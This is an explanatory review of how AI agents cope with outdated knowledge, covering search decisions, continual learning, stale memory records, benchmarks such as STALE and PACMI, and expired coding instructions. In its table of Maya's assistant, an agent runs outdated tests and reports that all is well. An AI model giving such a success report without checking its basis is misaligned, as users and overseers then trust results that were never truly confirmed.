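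Models are not yet good at telling which searches will help. GPT-5.5, a newer model than the one tested on deaths, scored 0.85 both without search and when it could choose whether to search, which it did 32% of the time. Choosing with hindsight whether to use search would have raised the score to 0.94. That figure is somewhat inflated, because a model's answers vary and picking the better of two raises the score even if search adds nothing. But Wu and colleagues found similar gaps in the other models.

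Better estimates of p can help an agent decide whether to search. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave agents an estimate of how likely they were to answer correctly without search. Their rule is to search if accuracy after searching, multiplied by a discount for searching, is at least as high as accuracy without searching. With 90% accuracy after a search and a discount of 0.9, an agent should search whenever its chance of being right without search is 81% or less. A model that is still 95% sure of a coach's name 18 months after its cutoff would skip the search, but one that has lowered its confidence to 52% would search.

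Agents with these estimates made better choices than agents without them. The researchers first had to correct the estimates, because the model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.618. They adjusted it using questions with known answers, which reduced the error to 0.029. They did not adjust it for the time since the model's training cutoff.

A fixed confidence threshold also treats a joke and an invitation alike, even though a mistake in the invitation would matter more. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection for agents that must decide whether to ask the user a question. Its method weighs the expected benefit of each question against the burden on the user. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

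### The change nobody thought of

A rule for choosing checks can only rank assumptions that the agent has listed. Phukan and colleagues describe a user who asks where to go on safari next month, when a drought near a popular reserve has driven the animals elsewhere. The agent confirms that the reserve is open and recommends it. It is easy to infer from the drought that sightings will be poor, but someone who starts from the safari would have to think of drought, disease, fires, road closures and many other possibilities.

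They therefore argue for *continual learning*, training a model on new information throughout its use. A model that had learned of Hoare's death would not suggest him in the first place. Even if it didn't remember an event exactly, having read that someone was seriously ill or that an election was coming might help it recognize which assumption to check, and it could search for the details. The developer also pays for the training once, while checks add to the cost of every request.

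This part of the argument is untested, and current training methods make it hard to keep a model up to date. Models learn the last months before their cutoff poorly, and training on new facts can damage older knowledge. Continual learning also would not update an agent's stored notes. Phukan and colleagues accept that some changes will always happen between the latest training and the user's request, so they expect agents to need both recent training to suggest what might have changed and searches to find out whether it did.

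## Can long-running agents tell when their own records have expired?

An agent that works for the same person for months keeps notes, which developers call its *memory*, and reads them back into its context in later sessions. A newer model would not correct outdated notes, and a web search usually can't either, because no web page records changes such as the user moving house.

### Six months with one assistant

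Suppose Maya, a data analyst in Seattle, starts using an assistant in January to plan trips, draft a newsletter and write code. By the end of June, five kinds of stored information have gone out of date.

| What ages | What the assistant has in January | What changes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved note | "Maya lives in Seattle" | In March, Maya asks for help setting up utilities in a Portland apartment | It recommends a dentist in Seattle |
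| Cached document | A hotel's price list | The hotel raises its prices in April | It budgets a trip at January's prices |
| Standing instruction | "Run the tests with this script" | A colleague writes a new script in May | It runs the old tests and reports that all is well |
| Knowledge of software | The function scipy.histogram | An upgrade in May removes the function | Its code crashes |
| Weights | The name of the local football coach | The club hires a new coach in June | The newsletter names the old coach |

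The crash is an immediate sign to the agent that something is wrong. The other errors are harder to notice, because the old tests still run and the Seattle dentist is a real dentist.

Developers usually update an assistant's built-in knowledge by switching to a newer model, because thousands of edits to an old one can damage it. After the switch, the model's knowledge may be more recent than the assistant's notes. If Maya's assistant gets a new model in the autumn, its January note naming the coach may be out of date, and a fixed rule to trust the notes would then produce the wrong name.

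An agent's notes may stay outdated even after the user explicitly corrects them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the memory of two personal agents. One of them, Hermes, kept outdated values in 27% to 47% of cases after the user had revised them. The audit also found that 86% to 100% of stored suggestions that users had never accepted were recorded as confirmed facts.

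### A later remark that cancels an earlier one

People seldom mention that something they said months ago is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 test cases in which a later remark makes an earlier one untrue without mentioning it. In one type, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in Portland. In the other, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and the assistant has to infer that they can't cycle to work for now.

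A language model wrote a remark and then a second one that conflicted with it. A model acting as judge rejected pairs that made the change obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. The researchers turned each remark into a conversation and placed both among unrelated chats in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

Each case has three questions. For the cyclist, one asks directly whether the user still commutes by bike. Another assumes so and requests a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third requests a commute plan for the week and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

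The researchers tested nine models on the chat history itself. They also tested five existing memory systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini, including LightMem, and their own system, CUPMEM. In each cell below, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on effects.

| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Task depends on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
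| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 4% | 39% / 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 2% | 9% |
| LightMem | 53% / 22% | 1% / 1% | 24% / 8% | 18% |
| CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68% |

Models failed most often by accepting an outdated assumption in the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always recognized that a fact had changed when asked directly, but usually accepted the old fact when the question took it for granted. Models also recognized changes without acting on them, and they did worse on the knock-on effects of a change.

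The other four memory systems scored 5% to 8%, slightly below GPT-4o-mini without a memory system. The comparison favors GPT-4o-mini alone a little, because it read a shortened history that always included both remarks.

When a new remark conflicted with an old record, LightMem found that record in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of the records it found as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory. When a question assumed the old fact, LightMem failed 99% of the time even though it had retrieved the new remark.

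CUPMEM resolves conflicts between a new remark and older records when the remark arrives. A model reviews the older records, including those in related areas, such as records about commuting when the user mentions an injury. It keeps, replaces or retires each one, and can also mark the current state as unknown. This helped most with direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary tasks that depended on the change, CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro reading the whole history.

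Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors, and the answer counted as correct is that the user no longer lives there. The user could be on vacation, so a good assistant would ask. Each case also has only one change, so the test doesn't cover recovery. If a user who cycles injures a leg and it later heals, the cycling record is right again and the injury record is out of date.

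### Relevant, retrieved and out of date

Most memory systems retrieve the records most similar to the current request. "Maya lives in Seattle" and "Maya lives in Portland" are equally similar to a request for a nearby dentist, so the system may well return both.

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the old record harms models' answers. They gave models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. One statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a higher-numbered one names Thomas Kyd, so the right answer in this test is Kyd.

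Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 such questions correctly when they saw the newest statement and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the old answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the old one. On a set of 100 questions, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 45% to 32%, although that text always included the newest statement.

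Part of this effect comes from what the models learned in training. Beaumarchais actually wrote the play, so both training and the old note favored the old answer. The training data contains nothing about where Maya lives, so an old note about her may mislead the models less.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on invented details, such as the refund a customer had agreed to. In the hard cases, the user changed the detail in a later session, and the agent had to act on the latest value. With memory that retrieved similar passages, GPT-4.1 mini had the latest value in its context in 55 of these cases but ignored it in 25 of them (45%). The true share is probably a little lower, because the program that made this count looked for the value in the agent's actions and sometimes missed it when it was reformatted.

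Memory that overwrites old values worked better. The table gives the range of success rates on hard cases across three models and three kinds of work.

| Type of memory | Success on hard cases |
|---|---|
| Retrieval of similar passages | 30–95% |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 80–100% |
| List of facts in which new values replace old ones | 70–100% |

Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model tested only on customer support, scored 75% with retrieval and 100% with each of the other methods. Adding retrieval to the list of facts lowered success because retrieval brought back the old values.

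The list of facts cost $0.00066 per session on easy customer-support cases, about half as much as giving the agent every past transcript. But on IT tasks that needed several facts at once, success dropped from 100% when hand-written patterns extracted the facts to 40% when a language model did.

An agent's memory can also lose facts that are still true. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a user who mentions a favorite cosmetics brand once. Other people's favorites come up in later chats, and the agent's memory eventually loses the user's own.

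### Replacing, dating and expiring records

To overwrite a record, a system must identify which one the new information replaces. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) give each fact a key, such as "Alex Chen, meeting time". A new value with the same key replaces the old one. With correct keys, none of 1,200 prompts contained an old value, compared with 70.3% without keys.

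Errors in the keys undo much of this. When the system missed 20% of matches, 37% of prompts contained an old value. When it wrongly merged records at the same rate, 22.5% of requests lost the current value. In chat histories without a list of possible keys, models connected at most 6.2% of updates to the records they replaced. The perfect result therefore depends on a list of possible keys, which an assistant for everyday conversation doesn't have.

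With dated records, a system can instead keep every version and choose the newest when it answers. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini on numbered statements like the ones about *Figaro*. The model averaged 67.2% when it answered in one step, 76.0% when it first listed every statement that could answer the question and then chose the newest, and 78.0% when a program chose from the list. Most of the gain came with the listing step, though the one-step version also used more randomness. On 45 questions about changes in long chat histories, listing gave no clear benefit. The model answered 26 correctly with it and 29 without it.

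The newest record should be the one stated most recently, which isn't always the last to reach the system. When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered 30% of histories out of order, the share of prompts that contained the right value and no misleading ones fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting by the stated time restored it. Always choosing the newest record also fails when a user asks about the past, such as where she lived in February.

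Sometimes two records conflict and an agent has no good reason to prefer either. In *MoM* (2026), two reports put the same object in different places until a later check resolves the conflict. A memory system that recorded the disagreement flagged it every time before the check and was right in 97.9% of cases afterward, compared with 57.1% for a system that simply stored the reports as text. Keeping only the last report hides the conflict. More cautious systems also leave more questions unanswered. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used fixed rules to cut wrong overwrites by 67.8% on one test and 45.3% on another, but these rules decided fewer cases than always accepting the last report.

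Recording a source lets an agent check a note before using it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a coding assistant that stores each fact about a project with references to the supporting lines of code. Before relying on a fact, the agent rereads those lines and saves a corrected note if they have changed. GitHub planted false notes in test projects and reports that agents consistently caught them.

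This check takes only a few file reads, but it works only for facts that can be confirmed in the code. For a user's preferences, Copilot relies on its "best judgment", according to GitHub's documentation. Attention to sources can also stop an agent from acting. In Mishra and Mishra's test, Claude Opus 4.8 had every past transcript but completed only 75% of the hard customer-support cases. It often quoted the revised refund correctly, then asked for a supervisor's approval because the change rested only on the user's word. A company may want its agent to seek approval in such cases.

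Copilot also deletes any record that goes unused for 28 days. Few facts suit this limit, because facts change at different rates. By the change-rate formula, a fact that changes about once in 20 years has a 0.4% chance of changing in 28 days, so deleting it nearly always discards a correct record, such as the steps for a yearly tax filing. A hotel price, however, can expire overnight, well before the limit. An outdated preference may survive indefinitely, because each use that Copilot judges valid can restart the 28-day count.

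### What else depended on the old fact?

When an agent replaces an outdated record, the conclusions it drew from that record remain. After Maya moves away from Seattle, her assistant may update her address but still keep a plan for her Seattle commute. Programs called *truth maintenance systems* have handled this problem since the 1970s by recording which premises support each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion when a premise fails.

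*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents' notes. Suppose an agent notes that a hotel has rooms, concludes from this that the hotel suits a trip, and uses that conclusion in a booking plan. If the hotel then sells out, PACMI follows the links between these records and relabels each one without deleting it.

| Record | New label | Use from then on |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel has rooms | Superseded | Mainly questions about the past |
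| The hotel suits the trip | Needs verification | Usable, with lower priority |
| The booking plan | Historical only | Mainly questions about the past |
| A similar note that doesn't depend on the first | Active | Normal use |

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with a question about the present, one about the past and one that assumed the old fact was still true. It answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Tracing accounted for less than half of that gain. Removing it lowered accuracy to 96%, or 11 errors instead of 3, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Removing a separate step that checks each question for outdated assumptions lowered accuracy to 83%. Each case had only six old notes, so the model nearly always saw the news even without tracing. Tracing might matter more for an agent with thousands of notes.

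PACMI checks every question, so it made 400 extra model calls in this test, compared with 100 for the alternatives that also process updates. It also received ready-made links between notes, which a real agent would have to record as it works.

The test shows why an agent should keep its old records. A method that rewrote notes in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past, while PACMI answered all of them. Such answers can still be useful to Maya, who may need her old Seattle address for a tax form. The test covers only notes that became outdated when the world changed, not notes that were wrong from the start.

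### Software that has moved on

Coding agents depend on *interfaces*, the functions that a software library offers and the inputs they accept. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 recent changes to Python libraries. When given a short description of the change, the models tried to follow it in 75% of cases, and 43% of those programs ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%.

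Programs that didn't adopt the change most often left out the required function (42%), and 16% of these failures involved the old one. The models were mostly small and date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones probably do better.

An agent's own experience can lead it to keep using software in an outdated way. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could seldom complete without information from an earlier task, but the right way to use the software had changed since then. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files that agents wrote after the earlier task recorded the old usage, as did 92% of the notes saved with a reusable script. Agents with written notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% when the earlier conversation was still in their context. In *Update from Hell* (2026), coding agents that upgraded a project's libraries often fixed some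 of the affected files and missed others.

Standing instructions for coding agents are usually kept in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can follow such a file even when the code contradicts it, and proposes a one-sentence fix. Some outdated lines are easy to find automatically. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a script that flagged file paths that had once existed in a project but no longer did. Two coding agents then confirmed that the instructions still presented those paths as current. This kind of script can't flag Maya's old tests, because the file still exists.

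### How long ago was that?

A date on a record helps only if the agent uses it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which the agent had looked something up and the user later returned to the subject. They varied the time in between and the kind of information, from stock prices to published regulations. People judged whether the agent should look the information up again.

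The score gives equal weight to making needed lookups and avoiding needless ones, so guessing earns 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model passed 65% with them. Timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether or not a lookup was needed. Models also did more lookups in longer conversations, as if the number of messages showed how much time had passed. A general reminder about elapsed time barely helped. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and fine-tuning on people's judgments greatly improved several small models.

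Some newer agents keep time well. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set period, from one minute to 60 hours. With access to a clock, GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, and Claude Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.86. When the researchers asked how long a finished run had taken and removed the time cues from its record, the typical error grew 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. Agents are likely to have similar trouble judging the age of an undated note. *AgentTime* doesn't test whether agents can judge if a three-week-old hotel price still holds, which is a different skill from keeping to a schedule.

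### Evidence from real use

Most of these results come from artificial histories. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), for example, simulates weeks to months of conversations, and models wrote the key conversations in *STALE*. With simulations, researchers know exactly when each fact expired, but they can't tell how often that happens to real users or how much harm it does.

In a controlled comparison published by GitHub, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Memory helped overall, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of valid notes from the harm of expired ones. The question now affects many more people, since GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced the feature's wider release in March.

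A company could measure the harm from expired notes by logging which notes an agent used, checking a sample against the facts on the day they were used, and counting the actions that relied on expired ones. No such figures appear to be public for agents in use for months. They would be hardest to collect for personal assistants, because often only the user knows that a note has expired.
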